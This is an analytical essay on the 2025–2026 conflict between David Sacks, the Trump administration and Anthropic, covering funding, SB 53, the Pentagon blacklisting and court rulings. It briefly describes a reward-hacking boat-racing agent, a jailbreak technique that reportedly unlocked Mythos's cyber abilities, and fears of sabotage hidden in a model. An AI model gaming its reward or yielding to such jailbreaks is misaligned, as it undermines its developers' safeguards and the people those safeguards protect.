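Most of Sacks's case was about who pays for warnings about AI risk. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, has funded much of the work on this risk. Its biggest funder in the field is Open Philanthropy, which gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Sacks relied on the article that Calacanis had shown, which draws on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. He described many organisations with similar names, the same talking points and often the same people, and called them "almost different fronts" for a single ideology.

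According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Sacks could have emphasized these donors more than he did, because three of them had also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round, Moskovitz took part in it, and Bankman-Fried was another early investor.

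Instead Sacks pointed to the marriage between Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Holden Karnofsky, who for years directed Open Philanthropy's grants. Sacks said that Karnofsky "doles out all the money", but this was out of date. Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and was working at Anthropic by the time of the podcast, a closer connection than the one Sacks described.

Sacks's inference from these links is much less secure. Sharing a donor doesn't make two organisations fronts for a common plan. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began working on AI safety in 2015, more than five years before Anthropic existed. In 2016 its staff estimated that there was at least a 10% chance of AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution by 2036, according to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. The donors therefore can't have taken up the cause to help Anthropic.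 More plausibly, Anthropic grew out of a community they were already funding. That supports Sacks on the shared ideology, but it undermines Palihapitiya, since a belief older than the company is unlikely to have started as a pitch to its investors.

By November 2025 Sacks was claiming that the money had turned the American public against AI. He cited polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, expected AI to do more good than harm, and he blamed the difference on "propaganda money". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the extinction that the billionaires talk about. This is a good reply, because a campaign about godlike AI should have made Americans afraid mainly of godlike AI. The gap between the two countries can also have many other causes,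 such as differences in trust in government or income growth. Sacks would need to show that American opinion of AI got worse as the spending rose.

Weiss-Blatt and Adelstein disagree about how the groups on her map are organized. She says the movement is "a top down one," not a grassroots one. He calls it fragmented and notes that the map includes university labs and blogs that share a vocabulary but don't necessarily coordinate. They could both be right, because a few donors can pay for most of a field without directing it. Sacks's account requires that the donors also direct the groups they fund.

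### The hires from the Biden administration

Sacks named two officials who had gone from the Biden administration to Anthropic. He described Tarun Chhabra as probably Biden's most powerful staff member on AI. Elizabeth Kelly was the founding director of the government's AI Safety Institute. Nobody disputes these hires. In his Senate testimony, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) gave his title as Anthropic's head of national security.

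That October, Amodei replied publicly that every major AI company hires policy experts from both parties and from recent administrations. He wrote that Anthropic had hired Republicans as well as Democrats, and that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term. This rebuts the suggestion that Anthropic is a Democratic organisation. But it doesn't resolve the more specific worry that people who wrote the rules for AI then went to work for a company those rules might favour, because that worry would apply to officials of either party.

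There is no evidence that Chhabra or Kelly shaped policy in the hope of a job. They joined Anthropic after leaving government, and a simpler explanation is that the company wanted people who understood both national security and AI, and few people outside the previous administration had worked on both. In March 2026, when Anthropic was fighting the Trump administration over military uses of Claude, Sacks returned to the hires and connected them with an older claim, for which MRC Free Speech America quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen said officials under Biden had told his team that AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist" because the government meant to confine the technology to a few large companies. Even if his account is accurate, it describes what those officials wanted while they were in government and doesn't show what Anthropic wanted.

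### A plan for global control

On the podcast Sacks said that all of this served an agenda of "global compute governance". He had looked up the term and found four elements: regulation of computing power, including access to advanced chips; rules on AI safety and security; international agreements; and "ethical and societal considerations". He matched these with what Biden's government had done. It had issued an executive order on AI about 100 pages long, drafted a 200-page rule requiring a licence to sell AI chips almost anywhere in the world, set up the AI Safety Institute and promoted the international summits.

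The match is fair up to a point, and some effective altruists do want international limits on computing power. But Sacks inferred a common plan from the resemblance, and the same policies appeal to people with different aims. An official might want to license chip sales to slow down AI everywhere, or only to keep the chips away from China. Sacks dealt with this by saying that the people who wrote the chip rule were "doomers" who had rebranded themselves as China hawks because Republicans would never accept their real reasons. That makes the theory very hard to test, because anything they say about China counts as part of the disguise.

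He also blamed the agenda for "woke AI", and mentioned Google's image generator, which had produced a black George Washington. Sacks offered nothing to connect Google's mistake with Anthropic or effective altruism.

Sacks acknowledged "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control and said he thought about it all the time, but he objected to treating it as the only risk. He put the chance that China wins the AI race at perhaps 30%, and the chance of a loss of control much lower. He most feared a government that uses AI to control its own citizens. Anthropic's defenders should take seriously his point that neither of Biden's long documents would have stopped a superintelligence from escaping control. He asked, in effect, why the government should get more power before anyone knows how to solve the problem.

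Sacks's comparison of the risks is incomplete because it includes their probabilities but not their harms. Suppose there is a 5% chance of losing control of AI and a 30% chance of a Chinese victory, and that losing control would be ten times as bad. Multiplying each probability by its harm gives 0.5 for the loss of control and 0.3 for the Chinese victory, so the less likely disaster deserves more attention. These figures are invented, but anyone who thinks a loss of control could mean human extinction will choose a multiple much larger than ten. Friedberg questioned the idea of a Chinese victory, asking who had won the Industrial Revolution and answering that factories had enriched people all over the world. Sacks replied that a race without a finish line is still a race.

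His point about power is better. It is a good reason not to create an agency with broad powers and no clear method, but a weaker objection to making companies publish what they know about their models, since nobody is likely to solve the problem without that information.

Towards the end of the discussion, Sacks said that many Republicans didn't realise who was paying for the ideology, and that the people behind it were "Trump haters" who needed to be "Loomered". The word refers to Laura Loomer, an activist who campaigns to have officials dismissed for disloyalty to Trump. Because Sacks was a White House adviser, the remark must have sounded like a warning to Anthropic.

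### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Sacks shifted his criticism from the network to Anthropic itself. He was responding to a speech at a Berkeley conference by Jack Clark, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's policy work. In the published version, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, then turning on the light and seeing that they were clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, we turn on the light and find real creatures, while some people spend a lot of money to convince us that we are looking at a pile of clothes.

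Clark supported his imagery with more ordinary reasons. In 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, had written about a program learning to play a boat-racing video game. The program was rewarded for its score, not for finishing the race, so it went round in circles, hitting the same targets, crashing into walls and catching fire. Clark thinks language models have the same problem, because their makers can reward only a rough measure of helpfulness and the models learn to satisfy that measure. He added that the latest Claude model sometimes seemed aware that it was a tool, and that AI systems had begun to write useful parts of the code for their successors. He admitted to being "deeply afraid", but also called himself an optimist about getting AI to work for people.

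The next day, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, joined in, accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

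Two sentences on X don't amount to an argument, but the missing steps are easy to supply:

1. Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI.
2. Its warnings are the main reason that states are passing AI laws.
3. These laws cost small companies more, in proportion to their size, than they cost Anthropic.
4. They therefore protect Anthropic from new competitors.
5. Anthropic wants this result and issues its warnings in order to get it.

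If all five are true, Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture. If only the first four are true, Anthropic sincerely supports bad laws that benefit it, a different accusation that would call for a different response.

Sacks could have used one passage in Clark's essay, where Clark predicted that there would surely be some crisis and observed that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". A suspicious reader will see a company waiting for a disaster so that it can get its laws passed. But the measures Clark went on to ask for were modest, and they would apply to Anthropic. He wanted the public to force AI companies to release data about jobs, about their users' mental health and safety, and about models that misbehave. Clark and Amodei were also writing about the boat in 2016, when they had no company of their own to protect, so it is hard to see the fear as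 something invented recently for commercial purposes.

The claim that Anthropic is mainly responsible for state AI laws is the weakest part of the argument. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws. One company with an unpopular chief executive could not have persuaded 99 senators. Many states had their own reasons to legislate, and most of the worries that Adelstein listed have nothing to do with Anthropic.

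### Amodei's reply and the California law

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and thought Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Amodei gave a longer answer a week later, on 21 October, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, that it worked with tens of thousands of them, and that damaging them would make no sense. He also defended SB 53, the California AI safety law that Anthropic had supported. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and, he said, exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual gross revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption.

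The point about customers is true but answers only part of the charge. Anthropic loses sales if a start-up that builds a legal assistant on Claude fails, but it would gain from the failure of a competitor that trains its own model to replace Claude. For such competitors, Amodei's defence depends entirely on the exemption.

The exemption is substantial. SB 53 applies only to developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which cost about $100 million in computing power in 2025. A start-up that builds on other companies' models therefore has no duties under the law. Of the developers above that threshold, only those with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a full safety framework. Few small companies spend $100 million on training one model, but any that do must still publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents to the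 state, so Amodei overstated the exemption a little.

The law's threshold is based on revenue, although Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) describes it as one of profit. The revenue threshold covers Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies the law was most obviously meant for. A profit threshold would have exempted both, because they were losing money in 2025.

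Sacks is right that compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies when a law has no revenue threshold. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, 1% for one with $500 million, and less than 0.1% for Anthropic, whose run rate was then $7 billion. SB 53 exempts the first company from almost all of its requirements, and the second can afford to comply. The law's fines are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation.

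A more careful critic could argue that SB 53 would give Anthropic a slight advantage over Meta or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little that it wasn't already doing, while other large companies might have to change their practices. But this would hardly hurt the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending, and a slight advantage over Meta is hardly worth antagonising the White House. Anthropic's earlier behaviour also doesn't fit well with the theory that it backs regulation for commercial gain. In 2024 it pressed California to weaken a stricter bill, SB 1047, and never fully endorsed it, even after legislators had made many of the changes.

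Amodei also emphasised where Anthropic agreed with the administration. He listed a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, public praise for the AI Action Plan and a good conversation with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. He wrote that Anthropic had opposed only a "single proposed amendment" to the budget bill, the moratorium. That is accurate about the bill but understates the disagreement. Later in the statement he argued that the real danger to American leadership was filling China's data centres with American chips, at a time when the administration had relaxed its limits on such sales.

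Amodei also answered the charge of political bias. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Sacks had publicly accused Anthropic of making "woke AI" and trying to bring it in through Democratic states. Amodei cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Anthropic's main model less biased than most large competitors' models. Since the institute has no reason to flatter Anthropic, this is better evidence than anything Sacks produced. However, the study covers only one Anthropic model, and Amodei himself warned that anyone can pick out a few answers to make a model look slanted.

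Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) treated the statement as damage control by a company that had changed none of its positions. That reading seems right. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. According to Nolan, he pointed out that the White House had just approved Claude for government use, and said the company had deliberately presented itself as "a foe of the Trump administration".

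Most of the people in this dispute had a stake in it. Axios' *New AI battle* asked whether Sacks could complain of regulatory capture when he and others on the White House's AI team came from wealthy technology firms. It also asked whether Anthropic could claim to fear AI while raising billions to build it. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a venture capital firm that had invested in it. Sacks responded by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, an accusation largely unrelated to start-ups or California.

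### From ideology to market power

In May 2025 Sacks blamed the government and philanthropists, and portrayed Anthropic as the place where their friends worked. By October he was accusing Anthropic itself of a strategy that harmed start-ups. His emphasis had changed, but the economic complaint had been there from the start. On the podcast he had already said that Biden's policies would have "anointed" two or three big AI companies as winners, and that in return the companies would put woke values into their models.

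Sacks also kept making the ideological complaint. On 3 November 2025 he appeared on the podcast of Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, which advertised the conversation in *David Sacks* (2025) as exposing the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies. About a week later he returned to the $1 billion and the Doomer Industrial Complex. He used whichever explanation suited the occasion, although a company cynically protecting its market should behave differently from one that belongs to a movement of true believers.

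Sacks made his most serious economic argument in the conversation at Andreessen's firm, which StationLM's *David Sacks on AI, Crypto, and America's Technology Future* (2026) summarises. He argues that Silicon Valley's great advantage is "permissionless innovation", the freedom to release a product without asking permission, and that if every new model needed the government's approval, progress would slow down and China would win the race. This argument doesn't apply to SB 53, which makes developers publish information but doesn't make them wait for permission, though it does apply to what Amodei later asked for.

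In May 2026 Sacks compared Anthropic with Standard Oil, the company with which John D. Rockefeller once controlled about 90% of American oil refining, and warned of a monopoly. This was a new kind of complaint, because a company can become a monopoly without a regulator's help and without frightening anyone about its product. Rockefeller became dominant largely by buying up his competitors and getting secret discounts from the railways. By this point Anthropic's sales had grown so much that Sacks could object to its size alone.

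The comparison is far-fetched as a description of the market in 2026. OpenAI and Google sell models that compete directly with Claude, and within two months Moonshot had released its open-weight Kimi K3, whereas Standard Oil never had to compete with a free product. The comparison is also awkward for Sacks, because the government broke up Standard Oil and he considers government control the worst danger in AI. Fortune reported that in June he called Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own part of the AI companies a "stupidity tax".

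By August Sacks was complaining that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences, which Americans associate with long queues. This charge was stronger than those he made in 2025, because the compulsory pre-release tests Amodei had called for the month before amount to prior approval, a much heavier burden than publishing a safety framework.

In the Fortune article *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) objected that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. In aviation, for example, a manufacturer can't sell an airliner until regulators have certified it, and flying became both common and extremely safe under that system. But Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and the cost of certification is one reason newcomers find it so hard to join them. Kahn's point therefore answers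 the fear that regulation will stop progress, but not the fear that it will keep out start-ups and concentrate the industry in a few companies.

In November Amodei went further and proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training at the leading labs. Axios reported that Sacks called this regulatory capture too. It would be an unusual case, because rules that apply only to the most advanced developers hold back leaders such as Anthropic and give the companies behind them time to catch up. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress extended the rules to smaller companies, or if approvals were so slow and expensive that new companies couldn't reach the frontier.

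## Anthropic's isolation in Washington

Anthropic had annoyed several officials, including Sacks, by July 2025, when the column called Amodei "a lonely figure in Washington". That was a fair description of his relations with the White House and the other AI companies. It was less true of the government as a customer, since the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic that month worth up to $200 million. Amodei's isolation came mainly from a fight over state laws, and his politics made it worse.

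### The state-law moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill, which included the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but no federal rules to replace them. Senate Republicans then turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money, because they were using a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill but is only for measures that affect the budget.

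Supporters of the moratorium worried about the number of state laws. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that of the 600 bills to regulate AI in the United States in 2024, 100 became law. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, OpenAI and Google pushed for the moratorium, arguing that differing state laws create legal uncertainty and stifle innovation. A company can't easily build a separate chatbot for each state, so it may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, including in states whose people never voted for them. The administration also feared that the state laws would slow American companies down while China was catching up.

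Amodei replied in his New York Times article that ten years was far too long for a technology that might change the world in two. The moratorium would stop the states from regulating AI when Congress hadn't acted, leaving nobody to make rules. He wanted a federal law requiring the leading developers to publish how they test their models for serious risks, and he accepted that such a law could replace the state ones.

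The single national standard he proposes would end the patchwork of state laws as surely as a ban on them would. Supporters of the moratorium could answer that Congress might take years to agree on a standard while the states kept passing laws. But if Congress is that slow, a ten-year ban could easily mean ten years with hardly any rules specific to AI. The moratorium therefore makes sense mainly to people who think AI will need few new rules before 2035.

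Anthropic also worked against the moratorium in private. On 30 May 2025 Albergotti reported in Semafor that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill, and that this had angered Trump's AI staff. At a White House meeting, officials complained about the lobbying and about Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration. They meant Kelly and Chhabra, whom Sacks also named, and Ben Buchanan, an adviser to Anthropic who had helped design Biden's worldwide licensing rule for AI chips and opposed Trump's plan to send such chips to the Gulf. Anthropic also employed Republicans, including the lobbyist Mary Croghan. Albergotti thought the lobbying might be unnecessary, since the moratorium already faced major obstacles in Congress and the courts.

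He was right about Congress. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, represents Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a milder five-year version of the provision, then abandoned it and proposed deleting the provision. On 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Nearly every senator had therefore just voted for the result Amodei wanted when the column called him lonely. Many had their own reasons, but his position was unusual only among AI companies and in the White House.

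The Washington Examiner calculates that Anthropic's spending on lobbyists rose from $180,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025. It also reports that Anthropic hired lobbying firms close to each party.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan three weeks after the Senate vote. The plan listed more than 90 measures to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and strengthen America's position abroad. Agencies were to remove rules that hold AI back and issue permits faster for data centres, chip factories and power supplies. The government would encourage open-weight models and help American companies sell complete AI systems to allies. It would also buy language models only from developers who kept ideological bias out of them. The plan included a weaker version of the moratorium, under which agencies would consider a state's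 AI laws when deciding where to spend AI money.

The plan only partly supports Amodei's complaint, made on the eve of its release, that politics had turned against safety. It called for research into how models work internally and how to control them, and for government tests of whether leading models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also called for customer screening by laboratories that make synthetic DNA.

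Anthropic welcomed these measures the same day, along with the faster permits and the wider use of AI in government. It objected that the plan did not legally require developers to publish their safety practices, and it continued to oppose any attempt to stop states from legislating. It also pointed out that allowing Nvidia to sell H20 chips to China conflicted with the plan's own call for tighter export controls.

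### Amodei and Trump

Given so much agreement on policy, personal politics probably explains much of the hostility. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that other technology companies won Trump over with donations, flattery and jobs for his allies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom Trump had once threatened with life imprisonment, gave $1 million to the inauguration fund. Greg Brockman of OpenAI became the largest donor to Trump's main political fund. Amodei, by contrast, had reportedly called Trump "a feudal warlord" in a Facebook post before the 2024 election. In March 2025 Anthropic took its legal work away from two law firms that had settled with the president.

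Amodei met Trump at the Pennsylvania energy summit and, in the autumn of 2025, joined him on a trip to Japan. But the White House left him out of a dinner for technology leaders in September 2025. The following winter, in an angry message to his staff that leaked, Amodei blamed the hostility on Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump or give him "dictator-style praise", and on its support for regulation and honesty about jobs. He later apologised for the tone, but Kahn thinks his explanation is probably correct.

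The diagnosis is also flattering, and loyalty can't be the whole explanation. Elon Musk had spent far more than Brockman on getting Trump elected, but he and Trump fell out in June 2025 when Musk attacked the same budget bill. An administration would resent a company that lobbied against one of its main policies whether or not the company had donated.

Amodei also chose some of this isolation. The Information reports that at a meeting with investors and advisers in 2026, one director suggested a charm offensive about the benefits of AI, such as new drugs. Amodei refused, saying, "The stakes here are more existential."

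### The Pentagon's terms

The most serious consequences came from a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest record of what went wrong. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even to conduct offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision.

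Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. The limits caused no trouble for most of two years. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month check, with both limits in force.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. For example, an agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records about ordinary people. In practice, those people are protected because nobody has time to read all the records,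 but a language model could read them. Better models might eventually resolve his objection to weapons, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

The Pentagon replied that elected governments make military decisions and that the law already limits them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, his worry was reasonable, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to decide. But that worry was a reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

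Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats contradict each other, since they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too valuable to do without.

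Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, departments including the Treasury and the State Department were ending their use of its technology. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft of the contract.

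Congress wrote the law behind that designation to address the risk that an adversary might secretly sabotage military systems. The Pentagon justified the designation with a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence before Lin showed that it couldn't, because a model doesn't change after Anthropic delivers it and the company can't access it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

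The remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic not to hide something in a model before delivering it. The fear has some basis, because nobody can yet inspect a large model thoroughly enough to rule this out. But it applies to every supplier, and the Pentagon tests each model before using it. Michael's memo attributed the special distrust of Anthropic partly to the company's public statements, citing its increasingly "hostile manner through the press".

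### Two courts

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the first designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone well beyond what the law allowed. That law did not let Hegseth bar defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

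The case in Washington concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic has so far lost it. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to pause the Pentagon's decision, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). Those who filed briefs supporting the company include the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google (the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

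On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude. The majority reasoned that Claude's restrictions and the unsettled contract could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). They also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

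The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supplier can be a supply chain risk without deceiving anyone. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's wording pointed to other kinds of threat. On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, had already argued against Lin that a military can't plan around a vital supplier who keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

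Henderson's reading seems better. Sabotage is dangerous because the victim doesn't know about it, whereas the Pentagon could read Anthropic's restrictions in the contract. Thayer has described a good reason for the Pentagon not to sign, but it never needed a security law to refuse. The answer also matters to the rest of the industry. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, calls the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that it creates uncertainty for contractors.

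For now both rulings stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run, but it can't stop contractors from using Claude for other work, and other agencies can't carry out Trump's order. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

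### A thaw over Mythos

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, other parts of the government wanted its newest model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos, which is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, available for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei discussed the model with senior White House officials. At about that time, the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let more agencies do so.

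The White House had earlier considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely. By 1 May it was slowly moving towards letting the company back in, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told Axios that other agencies look for exceptions so that the Pentagon's "failed negotiation" with a supplier doesn't restrict them.

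The Pentagon itself did not soften its position. That same day it announced agreements with seven other AI companies for work on classified networks. The day before, Hegseth had told Congress that Anthropic was run by "an ideological lunatic". Lin later counted the talks about Mythos against the government, because a government would not ask a company it suspected of sabotage to help secure critical software.

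### The export order of June 2026

The thaw lasted about six more weeks. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a public version of the same model with extra safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would have to switch off both models for everyone to comply, presumably because it couldn't check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users overnight. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

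The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic had limited Fable's ability to help with cyberattacks, but Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full abilities of Mythos. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so the claim didn't come only from competitors. Officials also used Anthropic's own warnings against it. According to Kahn, one told Politico that a company can't tell everyone its product might destroy the world and then expect the government to stay away.

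Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. It had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its faults. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks dangerous abilities of every kind. Anthropic suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow flaw, the leading companies could release almost nothing.

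More than 100 independent cybersecurity experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic on the technical question. The government never published the order or its evidence, so its claim is hard to assess. But Amodei had turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told him this was "a bad decision". Kahn considers the refusal a political mistake even if Amodei was right about the technology. The outcome supports Kahn's view, since a voluntary pause of a few days would probably have hurt Anthropic less than the order did.

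The legal basis was probably a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department often sends such letters about shipments of chips to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the method as established but the order's breadth as unprecedented, because it applied to every foreigner in the world. The order was also a reversal for an administration that had scrapped Biden's chip rule as a burden on innovation.

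Anthropic was in an awkward position because it had long argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It objected that the government should do so under a law, with a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. That distinction is real, but a company that asks for such a power should expect officials to sometimes use it on evidence the company finds weak.

After two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic was no longer the only company whose models the government was delaying. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, and that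 access was to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

### The effect on customers and sales

The blacklisting worried customers at first. More than 100 companies told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

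Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. But the $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue run rate of about $14 billion in February 2026. Particle News puts the run rate at $47 billion by the beginning of June.

This growth shows that the publicity did little damage to sales overall. Some of it helped, because many people dropped ChatGPT and downloaded Claude when OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. The growth doesn't prove that the blacklisting was harmless, since Lin blocked most of it after a month. Semafor found that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had also improved its standing among the engineers it wants to hire. The export order was different because it took a main product off the market just as the company was preparing to sell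 shares. Any lasting effect was small enough that in late July Axios still judged Anthropic's position perhaps the strongest of any AI lab, with business customers paying premium prices.

### The call for a slowdown, and relations in December 2026

By then Anthropic had begun to adapt. It hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with good connections to Trump's circle, and recruited more Republicans, including Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. Amodei let colleagues lead the negotiations over the export order. The Pentagon was unmoved, and on 24 July Michael said that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter".

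Within the AI industry, however, Amodei was becoming less isolated. In late July Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in asking the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" the most advanced work. In September Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to a December report in Axios. A year earlier, OpenAI and Google had opposed Anthropic in the fight over state laws.

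Anthropic's competitors risked little by supporting a call to slow down, since such a call binds nobody and a company that is behind gains if the leaders wait. But their support makes it harder to dismiss the warnings as one company's sales pitch, because they have little reason to help Anthropic sell.

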